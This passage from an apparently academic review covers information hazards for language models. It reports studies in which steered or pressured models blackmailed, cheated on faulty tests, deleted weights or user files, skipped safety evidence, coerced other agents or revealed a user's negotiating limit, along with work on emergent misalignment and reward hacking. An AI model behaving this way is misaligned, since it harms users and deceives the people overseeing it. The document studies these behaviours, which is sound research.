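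Goldenberg and Gross don't accept that these results show emotions, even functional ones. They argue that fear in people narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, all for the length of an episode, while a language model performs the same fixed sequence of calculations for each token, whatever it has just read. They add that brain-imaging studies haven't found a consistent signature for each human emotion, so finding one for fear in a model suggests that the model has learned the concept of fear. They would change their minds if a model's states produced lasting changes in how it processes information.

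Sofroniew and colleagues partly agree, since they found no persistent activity that stored the assistant's mood. The directions follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, so while Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions rather than the assistant's.

Bad news can still have a lasting effect, because the model can attend to anything in its context. In one test, a user said his marriage had been "really good" lately in one version and "really hard" in the other, then described an anniversary party in the same words. Activations in the model's later layers still differed between the versions during the party description, and its representation of "happy" was much less active before the reply in the "really hard" version.

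Whether we call the state an emotion matters little for information hazards, because a shift in the model's output can ruin its work either way. But since the state may not be an emotion, we can infer less about it from research on people. Fear narrows human attention, for instance, but we can't assume that a model with an active "afraid" direction will overlook details.

### A pain direction

The emotion study covered a single model. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for pain in 25 models whose weights anyone can download. They wrote 200 sentences, half of which described some kind of pain, including grief, humiliation, repeated failure and being forced to act against one's values. The other half described things that resemble pain in only one respect, such as fear without harm or a bodily sensation that didn't hurt. A model's pain direction is the difference between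 its average activity on the two halves, after a clean-up step like the one in the emotion study.

If we pick one pain sentence and one of the others at random, the pain sentence activates the direction more strongly at least 91% of the time in every model. Sentences about painless injuries activated it much less than sentences about painful ones. Models trained only to continue text also had the direction, so it probably comes from human writing rather than from training to be an assistant.

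The pain direction seems independent of other bad feelings partly because of how Tagliabue and colleagues calculated it. Its similarity to the direction for general negative emotion was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. But the calculation had already subtracted sentences about negative emotion. When they compared both with neutral sentences instead, the similarity rose to 0.77.

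They then tested the direction on 420 short conversations. Its activity was 0.43 standard deviations above average when the user mistreated the model, 0.35 below average in ordinary conversations, and 0.60 below when the user was the one suffering. Gaslighting and repeated rejection of the model's work scored highest. Threats to shut the model down activated fear (0.70) much more than pain (0.23), which makes sense if the pain direction represents present harm rather than danger.

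The wording of the insults explained only part of this. When the user aimed the same insults at himself, the direction's activation rose only about half as far above its level in ordinary conversations. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found more mixed results. He quoted 20 insults and threats as addressed to the assistant, to a colleague of the user, or to the user. All of them activated the direction, but in the later layers of three models, those aimed at other people usually activated it more than those aimed at the assistant. The direction therefore carries some information about who is being hurt, but it isn't specific to harm to the model.

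### What the pain direction does

Tagliabue and colleagues had the models continue neutral sentences ending in "I feel:", such as one about putting an object in a drawer, while steering them. Weak steering produced expressions of vague discomfort, and one model wrote that it was trapped in the drawer. Stronger steering produced statements of worthlessness and failure, and the strongest mostly produced repetition or nonsense. The models hardly ever mentioned a body.

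Tagliabue and colleagues ran the behavioural test on three Qwen 2.5 models. They first trained the models to stop replying that an AI feels no pain, then let them choose between two buttons. Under steering, the models chose to delete the user's photographs, another model's weights or their own weights in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% without steering. The 32-billion-parameter model answered factual questions as accurately with steering as without it, so steering hadn't simply broken the model.

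These models pressed the harmful buttons even when they gained nothing by it, whereas an animal in pain will make sacrifices for relief. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the state disrupts the models' usual avoidance of harm more than it drives them to escape.

Ferrara repeated part of the test and compared the pain direction with directions for sadness and fear and with a random pattern of the same size. These are his results for the 32-billion-parameter model without the extra training.

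| Harmful button and its alternative | No steering | Pain | Sadness | Fear | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photographs, or turn on a desk lamp | 0% | 80.2% | 29.2% | 3.2% | 22.5% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a desk lamp | 5.9% | 89.4% | 51.2% | 8.2% | 35.9% |
| Delete the user's photographs, or press a switch connected to nothing | 0% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 2.0% | 18.8% |

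Pain was more harmful than sadness when the alternative was the lamp, but sadness was just as harmful when the alternative did nothing. In another variant, the harmful button promised relief and deleted the user's files, while the alternative again did nothing. Sadness led to more deletions than pain did, 52.0% against 38.4%. In a smaller model, pain raised deletions from 3.5% to 48.0%, but a random pattern also raised them to 35.6%, so part of the effect seems to come from disturbing the model at all.

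Button order also mattered. In the relief variant, the steered larger model deleted the files in 67.3% of trials when the delete button came first and in 9.4% when it came second. Without steering, it never deleted them. Steering made the model careless about harm, but much of its apparent choice to delete the files came from a tendency to take the first option.

In all these trials, the researchers induced the state themselves. Mistreatment in a conversation activates the same direction, but we can't assume it does so strongly enough to make a model delete anything. The emotion study comes closer to showing that reading can change behaviour through such a state, because "desperate" rose without intervention as the model read and worked, and raising or lowering it changed what the model did.

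### Models don't report the state

A person who knows she is upset can put off a decision until she calms down. Ferrara tested whether models could recognize the pain state in themselves. He steered them while they did neutral tasks, then asked whether anything had changed and offered five answers: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing.

The 32-billion-weight model never named pain in 2,880 steered trials. Smaller models named it no more often than one would expect from the altered text they had just written. Keeping the direction active during the question made little difference. At about the original study's dose, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

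Just before a model answered, a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, could tell pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy. After a little extra training, models reported the state correctly on every new task, but they didn't gain a general ability to describe their own states. When Ferrara trained models on pain and some other directions and then tested them on sadness, they mostly reported pain.

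Under stronger steering, an unsteered model detected pain better than the steered model's own account did. It recognized pain in 15–79% of the steered answers when it read them as someone else's writing. A model's statement that a document hasn't affected it is therefore poor evidence either way. Checking its behaviour or internal activity would be more useful.

### Traumatic stories and therapy sessions

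Other researchers have tried to upset models with text alone, without directly altering their internal activity. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-item questionnaire that clinicians use to measure anxiety. Its score was initially in the range for little or no anxiety, but rose into the range for high anxiety after it read a story about a traumatic event, such as a car crash or a military ambush. A relaxation text after the story brought the score partway back down.

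GPT-4 may have been reproducing patterns from its training text, which describes how people respond to trauma and how anxious people fill in questionnaires. Schulz and Scheuber tested this by asking three models from other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. All three predictions matched the direction and size of both the rise and the fall in GPT-4's scores. Because anyone familiar with the literature would expect GPT-4's answers, it's impossible to tell from them whether it was in an anxious state or was only writing as an anxious person would.

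Schulz and Scheuber also reran the experiment on four models. The score rose and fell in all of them, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the relaxation texts lowered it by more than any of the forecasts had predicted. They regard this larger drop as a reason to study that model's internal workings rather than as evidence of anxiety. They also audited 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states, and found that none had ruled out extrapolation from training text.

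In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2026), Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues put models in the role of therapy clients and asked them standard questions about their past, relationships and fears. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini described their training as a chaotic childhood, corrections as punishment and safety testing as betrayal, though nobody had suggested these comparisons. Claude repeatedly declined the role and said that it had no feelings.

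Khadangi and colleagues ran 525 sessions to find the source of the stories. Starting a new conversation for each question made little difference overall, so the stories did not simply build up over the course of a conversation. Contradicting the stories had no detectable effect. Khadangi and colleagues conclude that each model has a stable way of describing itself, but they do not claim that it suffers.

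The anxiety scores were far less stable. With a warm therapist, 80% of sessions produced scores that would indicate moderate or severe anxiety in a person, and with a therapist who used a cognitive therapy style, 96% did. With a neutral therapist, or one who kept firm boundaries, none did. Scores also depended on how the questions were presented. One version of ChatGPT got the maximum score on a worry questionnaire when given the questions one at a time, and close to the minimum when given them all together. ChatGPT and Grok often recognized a complete questionnaire and then gave healthy answers.

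A person may also tell a sympathetic therapist more. But a measure that changes from severe anxiety to none depending on the interviewer's manner provides little evidence about any state the model carries into other work.

The objection about familiar stories is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a model to study human anxiety. It matters less for information hazards, because merely playing an anxious person could make the model do worse on its next task. Questionnaire scores don't measure this effect, so we would need to compare the model's work on an unrelated task with and without the story.

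The steering experiments largely avoid the objection because the model receives the same text in every condition. However, a direction derived from stories about desperate people may represent a character the model learned from fiction, and steering may lead the model to play that character.

### What developers have done

Anthropic has suggested monitoring the "desperate" direction while a model is in use, as an early warning of bad behaviour. It advises against training models to hide signs of emotion, because they might learn to conceal the state without losing it. It also suggests training models on more text in which people cope well under pressure. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training that came after learning to predict text made the "gloomy" and "broody" patterns more active and the "enthusiastic" pattern less active.

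In August 2025, before these studies of internal states appeared, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its chat apps. The models were to do this only as a last resort, when a user persisted with abuse or requests for seriously harmful material. Anthropic described it as a precaution in case models have welfare, which it considers uncertain. The user can start a new conversation immediately, but the model begins it with an empty context, so any state that depended on the abusive messages is gone.

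Leaving a conversation protects a model from someone who has nothing useful to tell it. Leaving wouldn't help when tests fail, because the model has to deal with the failures to do its job.

### Harm to behaviour and harm to well-being

Bostrom's psychological reaction hazard concerns the distress itself. Distress can also affect what people do, for example by leading them to make a poor decision in a panic, and this effect on behavior has an analogue in language models. In at least one model, bad news activated a state that made blackmail and cheating more likely. The best evidence comes from a few artificial scenarios, and nobody knows how often something similar happens in ordinary use.

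We can weigh these consequences against the value of the news. Suppose a fact improves a model's work by 2 units on average, but the state it triggers raises the probability of an action that does 10 units of harm by s. The model does better without the fact if s is above 0.2. Calming the model could lower s while leaving it informed. People have this option only to a limited degree. Calming would need careful testing, since making the tested model less nervous led to more blackmail.

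The distress-like state also ends more completely than grief does. Schulz and Scheuber point out that a state dependent on text in the context disappears in a fresh conversation. Bad news could still have a lasting effect if developers later trained the model on the conversation containing it.

Bad news can lower a model's well-being only if the model has well-being. Tagliabue and colleagues note that on most views, unpleasant experiences would be enough for a system to have welfare, but it is an open question whether a state that merely works like pain would count. Asking the models doesn't help. Gemini described shame and Claude denied having feelings, while Ferrara's models failed to report a state that he had put in them.

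If models do feel distress, a model would be harmed as soon as it read upsetting news, even if its work didn't get worse. Clearing the context afterwards wouldn't undo the harm, and having a separate copy read the news would only move the distress to that copy.

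## Experiments on temptation, bias and imitation in language models

Information can worsen an agent's choices and judgments without upsetting it. A description of wine may tempt a recovering alcoholic who enjoys reading it, and an irrelevant number can distort a calm person's estimate. An idealized agent would be immune to both effects, but language models learned to write from people and may have acquired some of their weaknesses.

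### Two ways to lack willpower

The claim that an AI has no willpower can mean either that it has no urges to resist, or that it has urges, or something that works like them, and can't restrain them. In the second case, the AI would be worse off than most people, because it would give in to every temptation.

Stephen Omohundro used the word "drive" for tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom objected to the word, pointing out that an advanced AI may have no urges for willpower to resist. For example, an agent that seeks computing power only because its goal requires it does not need willpower.

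Only tests can show whether language models experience anything like temptation, and even then the results can be ambiguous. A model may take a forbidden shortcut because something like an urge overcame it, or because the shortcut served the goal it had been given. Testing the model again with clearer instructions can help distinguish these explanations, since clearer instructions should help a confused agent more than a weak-willed one.

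### Whether models avoid looking

Nearly half of the dictators in Dana's experiment chose not to find out how their choice would affect their partner, and some probably wanted an excuse. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* uses a benchmark called SAFE to look for the same pattern in models. The model plays a professional who is about to launch an AI system, such as an assistant for emergency triage. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing. The model can inspect safety evidence first or launch at once.

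The 900 scenarios cover five fields and vary in how likely a problem is, how serious it would be, what looking costs and how the evidence is presented. Each of four models went through every scenario five times. A further test used 50 scenarios to find out why models skip looking. The table gives the share of runs in which each model looked.

| Condition | o3 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
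|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, with a named report on offer | 48.3% | 68.4% | 72.3% | 96.3% |
| Further test: looking is free | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Further test: looking costs 60 points | 18% | 33% | 32% | 72% |
| Further test: looking is free, but the model must fix any problem it finds, which may delay or cancel the launch | 40% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Skipping an inspection that uses many points can be sensible. If every problem would make the launch fail, inspecting saves 150 points whenever there is a problem. That averages 15 points if the chance of a problem is 10%, and 105 points if it is 70%. An ideal agent would give up 60 points to inspect in the second case but not in the first. The models responded much less to the odds. Raising the chance from 10% to 70% increased inspection by only 13 to 21 percentage points in the three models whose rates had room to rise. Severity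 had a far larger effect, taking o3's inspection rate from 15% to 89%.

In the last row of the table, o3 and Sonnet looked less when finding a problem would both oblige them to act and threaten their payoff. This looks like strategic ignorance, but most of o3's drop came from the threat to its points. When the models had the same duty and the prompt didn't mention delay or cancellation, o3 looked 86% of the time and Sonnet 96%.

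An idealized agent could have the same reason to skip an inspection. Good's theorem assumes that an agent can ignore whatever it learns, but an agent with a duty to act on what it learns can't. Suppose an inspection turns up a concern 10% of the time, and each concern has a 20% chance of making the launch fail. If a successful launch earns 100 points and a failed one loses 150, launching despite a concern is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 50 points on average. If the agent has to cancel instead, it gets nothing, so inspecting lowers its score by 0.1 × 50 = 5 points on average.

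When models already lost 60 points for looking, adding the duty made two of them look more often. GPT-5.5 rose from looking 33% of the time to 47%, and Opus from 72% to 92%, even with no mention of cancellation. A person seeking an excuse would look less often. The duty may have made the inspection seem like a required procedure.

The clearest exception is o3. In another test, the benchmark reran cases in which a model had skipped the evidence, this time without the duty to act on it. o3 then looked at the evidence in 64% of its cases, compared with 8% for Sonnet and none of 23 for GPT-5.5. But a duty without the threat had reduced o3's inspections by only 14 points.

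The models also explained their choices, and another model sorted the explanations. It classified no skips as strategic ignorance, a label for explanations that treated not knowing as useful. It checked skips for that label before any other, so no example could have been missed because another label matched first. But stated reasons may not be the real ones. When the benchmark changed how the evidence was presented in borderline cases, 48–80% of decisions changed, depending on the model, while only 20–68% of explanations mentioned the change in presentation. Sonnet, by contrast, mentioned a raised probability in at least 92% of its explanations but changed its decision in 30% of cases.

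Models that looked usually acted on what they found. When the finding called for a halt, they halted 88–100% of the time. At least in these scenarios, models seldom launched when they knew about a problem.

### Choosing between sooner and later

Knowledge could harm the person in the earlier example because she gave extra weight to immediate pleasure. Researchers look for this tendency in models by offering them a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) treats each option's value as the reward multiplied by a weight that depends on the delay.

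The shape of that weight determines whether plans survive. If it shrinks by the same fraction every month, which economists call exponential discounting, the passage of time alone never reverses a preference. Hyperbolic discounting does allow reversals. It makes a reward A after a delay D worth

A / (1 + kD),

where a higher k means more impatience. Suppose k is 0.1 per month. An agent choosing between $1,000 in twelve months and $1,200 in fifteen values them at about $455 and $480, so it plans to wait. A year later the choice is between $1,000 now and $1,200 in three months, which is worth only $923, and the agent takes the $1,000.

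*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts one to 60 months later. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted its answers, and across several models the fit improved with model size. If a model acted on such preferences, it would abandon its own plans. But in most of the models *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested, including several that reason at length before answering, willingness to wait didn't vary consistently with the size of the reward and the length of the delay.

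Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models a 27-question test of impatience designed for people. They use the term "functional self-control" for behaviour that matches human self-control, whether or not the model feels anything. All seven models were patient at first, with a typical discount rate, k, between 0.0003 and 0.006 per day (a higher k means more impatience). Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it was under pressure multiplied k by 2.8 on average, though three models didn't change. When the model was given the same sentence after answering the questions once, k was 12.6 times as high as in its first answers.

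At a discount rate k of 0.002, $100 in thirty days is worth about $94 today. Multiplying k by 2.8 lowers that to $86, and multiplying it by 12.6 lowers it to $57. The pressure was the same both times, so Ozer and Nti conclude that the models mostly took the repeated question as a request for a different answer. A scenario of failure and criticism that never used the word "pressure" had almost no effect once they excluded answer sheets that gave the same letter for every question.

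Language models also showed human impulses when told to. Ozer and Nti gave seven models work dilemmas with an honest option and a dishonest or harmful shortcut. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut once in 700 dilemmas. Told to assume human-like stress, frustration and a drive for self-preservation, they chose it 64 times in 700, and two models accounted for nearly all of these cases. The answers contained many of the excuses people make, such as having no choice or planning to fix the problem later. The models can evidently write as someone with weak willpower would, which becomes a hazard if something in ordinary work triggers the same imitation and the model acts on it.

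### Shortcuts when a model knows how it is scored

A model's statements about shortcuts are a poor guide to its behavior. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small programming tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could both follow the specification and pass all the tests. They instructed the model to follow the specification, but also told it that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed.

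Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and almost always reported the faulty test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of attempts, although it had chosen no shortcuts in 200 dilemmas. Qwen3.7-Plus cheated in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Ozer and Nti later added Kimi K3, which cheated in 69%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which cheated every time.

The models seem to have been resolving an ambiguity in their instructions, and most of them resolved it in favour of the score. Their behaviour looks like weakness of will because they recognized the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the attempts in which they cheated, and in about a third they called the solution a hack or cheating. But when the instructions included one more sentence, saying that the specification took priority and that reporting the conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts,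 whether or not the prompt described repeated failures. An agent overcome by temptation would be unlikely to recover so completely after one clarification.

Pressure may still have some effect. Among the three models that cheated in the original set, a history of failure and criticism raised cheating from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown left it at 67%. Ozer and Nti noticed this only after their planned analysis did not establish an overall effect of pressure, but it is consistent with the steering experiments in which a desperation-like state made cheating more common.

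A model can cheat in this way only if it sees the faulty test, which contradicts the specification. Ozer and Nti recommend checking results against tests that the model hasn't seen, though they didn't try this. Seeing the test made most of the models worse at following the specification but helped them get their work accepted, so whether it harmed them depends on which of these we take to be their goal.

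### Drifting from an assigned goal

A person on a diet may give in after weeks of small temptations. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for similar behaviour in models managing a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, then sent it news and emails that favoured the other goal without telling it to change. They measured drift as the drop in the share of the budget invested in stocks that suited the assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

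All four models drifted in both directions. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimize emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift significantly. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

Those models were from 2024. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the profit goal and an explicit prompt, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds except in the older GPT-4o-mini. But when they let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 rounds and then had other models take over, several of the newer ones continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal.

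This comes close to Bostrom's role model hazard, because knowing better didn't always help. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting typically seemed to identify the right goal but failed to pursue it well. The record of GPT-4o-mini's trades was accurate, and a model could have used it to see what needed correcting.

A model's own earlier actions can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 rounds, then changed the goal in the system prompt, which holds the main instructions, to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched to the new goal.

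Arike and colleagues connect drift to pattern-matching, in which a model continues whatever pattern fills its context. They found that models did this more as the context grew. This explanation doesn't assume that the model feels any urge, and it suggests that a record could lead a model towards dull or unrewarding behaviour as easily as towards attractive behaviour.

Some of the measured drift was mild. In another version of the task, where the goal changed partway through, most models then invested new money correctly but kept unsuitable stocks they already held, which still counted as drift. The effect also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where models had to sort a queue of patients, most recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini.

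### Numbers that pull on an estimate

An irrelevant number can pull an estimate towards it, as the wheel of fortune did in Bostrom's example of a biasing hazard. Psychologists call this anchoring. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models from four families on anchoring and five other biases. Each item had two versions that differed only in the feature that biases people. Kraishan scored how far the second version moved the answer, as a fraction of the answer scale. A positive score means the model's answer moved in the same direction as people's answers do.

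Anchoring moved answers by 0.163 of the scale on average and appeared in every model. Changing the wording from gains to losses, or the reverse, moved the models' answers by 0.336 in the opposite direction from people's. Three more biases, including loss aversion, were also reversed in all seven models, although with only five items each, this may not generalize. We therefore can't assume that a model has a bias just because people do, and a test for only the human direction could miss a large error.

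In Kraishan's tests, models that reason before answering did no better than comparable models that don't. Across all six biases, their answers moved slightly more, by an amount that could easily be chance. Longer reasoning didn't help either, though the tests covered only a narrow range of lengths. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned for longer when given a larger allowance, and even then it averaged no more than about 620 tokens. Telling models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring items, but only by 0.015 on average.

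Other studies disagree about whether reasoning reduces anchoring. Jhang (2026) reviews them in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, and Takenami and colleagues found less in reasoning models that negotiated prices. But Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the models reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the anchor. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found mostly human-like anchoring in six open models, though the size of the effect differed greatly between them.

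Confidence may explain part of the disagreement. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, while unsure models shifted toward it even when they were right. A newer model may therefore show little anchoring on familiar questions and a good deal on harder ones.

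Moving towards a number isn't always a mistake, since an uncertain agent should listen to a reliable source. Jhang designed a test to separate the two cases. The model sees a number 1.5 times too high or too low, and the prompt attributes it either to a random number generator or to a reliable reference. Suppose the true answer is 300, so the anchors are 450 and 200. If a model answers 330 after the high anchor and 270 after the low one, its index is

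ln(330/270) / ln(450/200) ≈ 0.25,

so the answers moved about a quarter as far as the anchors. With a reliable source, that could be good judgement. With a random number, an ideal agent would score 0.

### Information a model should ignore

Many mock jurors couldn't set aside an illegal recording once they had heard it. Lou and Sun's results suggest that models have a similar difficulty, since telling them to ignore a number didn't work. Irrelevant material can also affect a model even when it doesn't favor any particular answer. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), such material lowered models' confidence on all but one of the measures used.

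In Jhang's test for hindsight bias, a model first estimates how likely an outcome is. In a separate call, it is told that the outcome happened and instructed to ignore that fact and judge from the situation alone. If the estimate is 40% in the first call and 55% in the second, hindsight has added 15 percentage points. Another version omits this instruction, which shows how much it helps.

Jhang cites work by Matsuura and colleagues that found shifts of this kind when models compared clinical timelines. Li and colleagues found limits to how well models can simulate ignorance of recent events when they make forecasts. Both results complicate testing forecasting models on past events. Jhang also tried asking for five weighted estimates instead of one, but this did not consistently reduce bias.

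A model can also ignore too much. Developers train models not to let a person's race or gender influence their answers. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested how models treat a report when given a description of the person who made it. With no description, they treated the report as worthless in 13% of sessions. In the comparison with the widest gap, they declined to assess a reporter described as Black 46% of the time and one described as white 9% of the time. When they gave an assessment, they trusted the Black reporter slightly more.

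Here a true fact about the reporter, their race, led the models to disregard useful evidence, apparently because they were avoiding a forbidden inference. An ideal agent could ignore the reporter's race and still use the report.

Models can't reliably set information aside, so their promises to disregard it are weak protection. Jhang notes that work by Christian and Mazor distinguishes telling a model to ignore information, which leaves it in the context, from withholding it.

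### Learning from bad examples

Bad examples in a model's training data can do more lasting damage than bad examples in its context. Training a model to do one narrow thing wrong may make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For instance, a model that learned to cheat on programming tests might become more likely to deceive its users.

Developers could try to prevent this by changing what the model believes about cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested that idea with synthetic documents, invented texts that present a claim as common knowledge. The model first trained on about 56,000 documents that described exploiting a flawed score as compatible with good behaviour. One was a magazine-style article on how AI safety researchers had come to value the search for such exploits. The model then trained on 103 programming problems with faulty tests,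 where it could earn rewards by cheating. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), training a model to have a good character also failed to prevent it from cheating on new tasks after it had trained on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. The paper compared the open model gpt-oss-20b with two character-trained versions, one based on assigned rules and the other on values, and gave all three the same training on the programming tasks.

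Another approach adds context that changes what a model learns from a bad example. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation prompting, in which developers add an explicit justification for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. The model can then associate cheating with that instruction, and may be less likely to cheat when the instruction is absent. Evaluation-conditioned training itself adds evaluation labels to the training data, so that a model can learn how behaviour under weak oversight relates to the behaviour its developers want. The paper reports two deliberately small experiments with this method.

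Much of this concerns rewards more than knowledge. A model that earns points for cheating is practising it, and might change in the same way even if it had never read about cheating. To show that information alone causes harm, researchers would have to train a model on accurate accounts of misbehaving AI, without rewarding it for copying them, and compare it with a model trained on similar accounts of AI that behaved well. The *Shallow Beliefs* documents are weak evidence about this because they were fiction, and were meant to soften the effect of later rewards. For now, the inherited drift that Menon and colleagues found is better evidence that an accurate record of bad behaviour can spread it.

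### Why a changed goal counts as a harm

Suppose one of the simulated fund managers starts with the goal of cutting emissions, reads a long record of profitable trades, and ends up pursuing only profit. Whether the record harmed the manager has to be judged by its original goal. The manager may do very well by its new goal, but if that were the right standard, no change of goals could ever harm an agent.

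Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to prevent changes to their goals applies only to final goals. A manager that sells a company's shares after learning the company's true emissions has changed its plan in order to serve the same goal, so the information helped.

Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same goals may matter more than keeping a particular copy running. People seem more relaxed about changes to their goals, perhaps because they often don't know exactly what their final goals are.

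An agent can also have good reason to change its goals. It might want to become more compassionate for its own sake, or need others to see that it will keep its promises. It might drop a goal that takes up storage and will almost never affect a decision. An agent that expected a text to change it in one of these ways would have a reason to read the text.

To apply this to a language model, we have to decide what its original goals were. Arike and colleagues use the goal given in the model's instructions, which avoids claims about its inner states. By that standard, a model acting as a fund manager is harmed when it drifts from its goal, because it does worse at the job it was given. Changes made in training have no such simple reference point. If a model really had a goal of cheating, training that removed the goal would be a loss by the model's own standards but would benefit everyone who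 used the model.

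## Threats and exploitation of AI systems in tests and in use

In theory, a threat can work on any agent that values something its opponent can damage, and anyone who holds a secret can become a target. A test or incident shows this happening to a real AI system only if the system has true information and the system or the people it acts for do worse because it has that information.

A credible threat meets the first condition because the reader learns what will really happen if they refuse. Bluffs, fake invoices and hidden commands don't meet it, so they fall outside Bostrom's definition. If a model reads a credible threat and carries on as before, the threat doesn't meet the second condition, because the model's work is no worse.

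### Threats and tips in prompts

Some users threaten language models or promise them tips, hoping for better answers. Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School tested both in *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025), using two sets of difficult exam questions. Threats and tips generally did not significantly change a model's overall score, although they could greatly raise or lower its accuracy on a single question.

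This is weak evidence about coercion. A blackmailer demands something the victim would rather keep, and gets it only if she believes his threat. The models had already been asked to answer correctly, so the threats demanded nothing they had reason to refuse. The models also had no grounds to believe that anyone would carry out the threats.

### Threats from another agent

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested threats that an agent could carry out. In three of their settings, one language-model agent asked a second to approve a proposal, and the second agent's written rules gave it grounds to refuse. The researchers told the first agent to win approval by persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, they gave it tools that could disrupt the second agent's work or raise the risk of harm to a named person, and the second agent saw an alert when the first used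 them.

| Method | Rise in approvals when the agent used the method as instructed | Rise across all runs with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 17.7 points | 18.9 points |
| Deception | 35.5 points | 31.2 points |
| Coercion | 15.0 points | 5.7 points |

The last column is lower for coercion largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95% of its runs. Both columns may be too high because an agent could try again after a rejection, whereas the comparison runs ended at the first decision.

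Even the smaller rise may not be due to threats. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats in these settings and won approval in 18% of its coercion runs. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98% of its runs and also won approval in 18%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 made threats in every run and won approval in 13% and 12%. No agent cited the threat as a reason in a message approving a proposal. Smith and colleagues suggest that the approving agents may have found the other agent's arguments convincing, or that the arguments let them give in without appearing to back down, as people and states do.

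When agents rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time, and 77% of the time they stated that it had no bearing on their decision. Their refusals couldn't deter threats here, because the researchers had instructed the other agent to use coercion regardless of its chance of success.

Threats had a clearer effect when two assistants had to arrange a meeting for their users. An assistant told to use coercion got its preferred time in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% for one told to negotiate fairly. But 44.7% of the coercion runs ended with no meeting, mostly when the other assistant was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the threatening assistant turned down. These runs had a lower limit on turns, which may have added to the failures. If one assistant gave in, its user got a worse time, and if neither did, both users were left without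 a meeting.

### Threats against a goal the model was given

A more direct test would give a model a new goal and see whether threats against that goal start to work. Oesterheld and colleagues come close in their experiments with decoy threats. They wanted a model to respond to a threat to burn money as it would to an ordinary threat against its user. They also wrote a version of each scenario with a threat against something neither the model nor its user had reason to care about, to check that their methods hadn't changed how the model responded to threats in general.

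Fine-tuning was one of the two methods that worked well. Oesterheld and colleagues took the model's response to an ordinary threat and trained the model to respond the same way to the matching threat to burn money.

This training teaches the model to respond to one kind of threat, and the model may not value unburned money more generally. A threatener gains just as much from a model that only acts as if it had something to lose, so developers could make a model vulnerable to threats against almost anything without giving it feelings.

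### How negotiators reveal their limits

For a week in December 2025, about seventy people at Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell things for them. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. Such an agent usually needs to know its user's reservation price, the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. An opponent who learns this limit can hold out for that price.

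Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how often AI agents reveal their user's limit in a negotiation. Each of 17 models negotiated refunds, bills, sales and other deals for a simulated user in 1,435 scenarios. Depending on the model, the agent stated the limit in 2–80% of scenarios. In one case, an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. Her agent asked for $165, but added that she would file a complaint if they couldn't agree on at least $145. The provider settled at $145.

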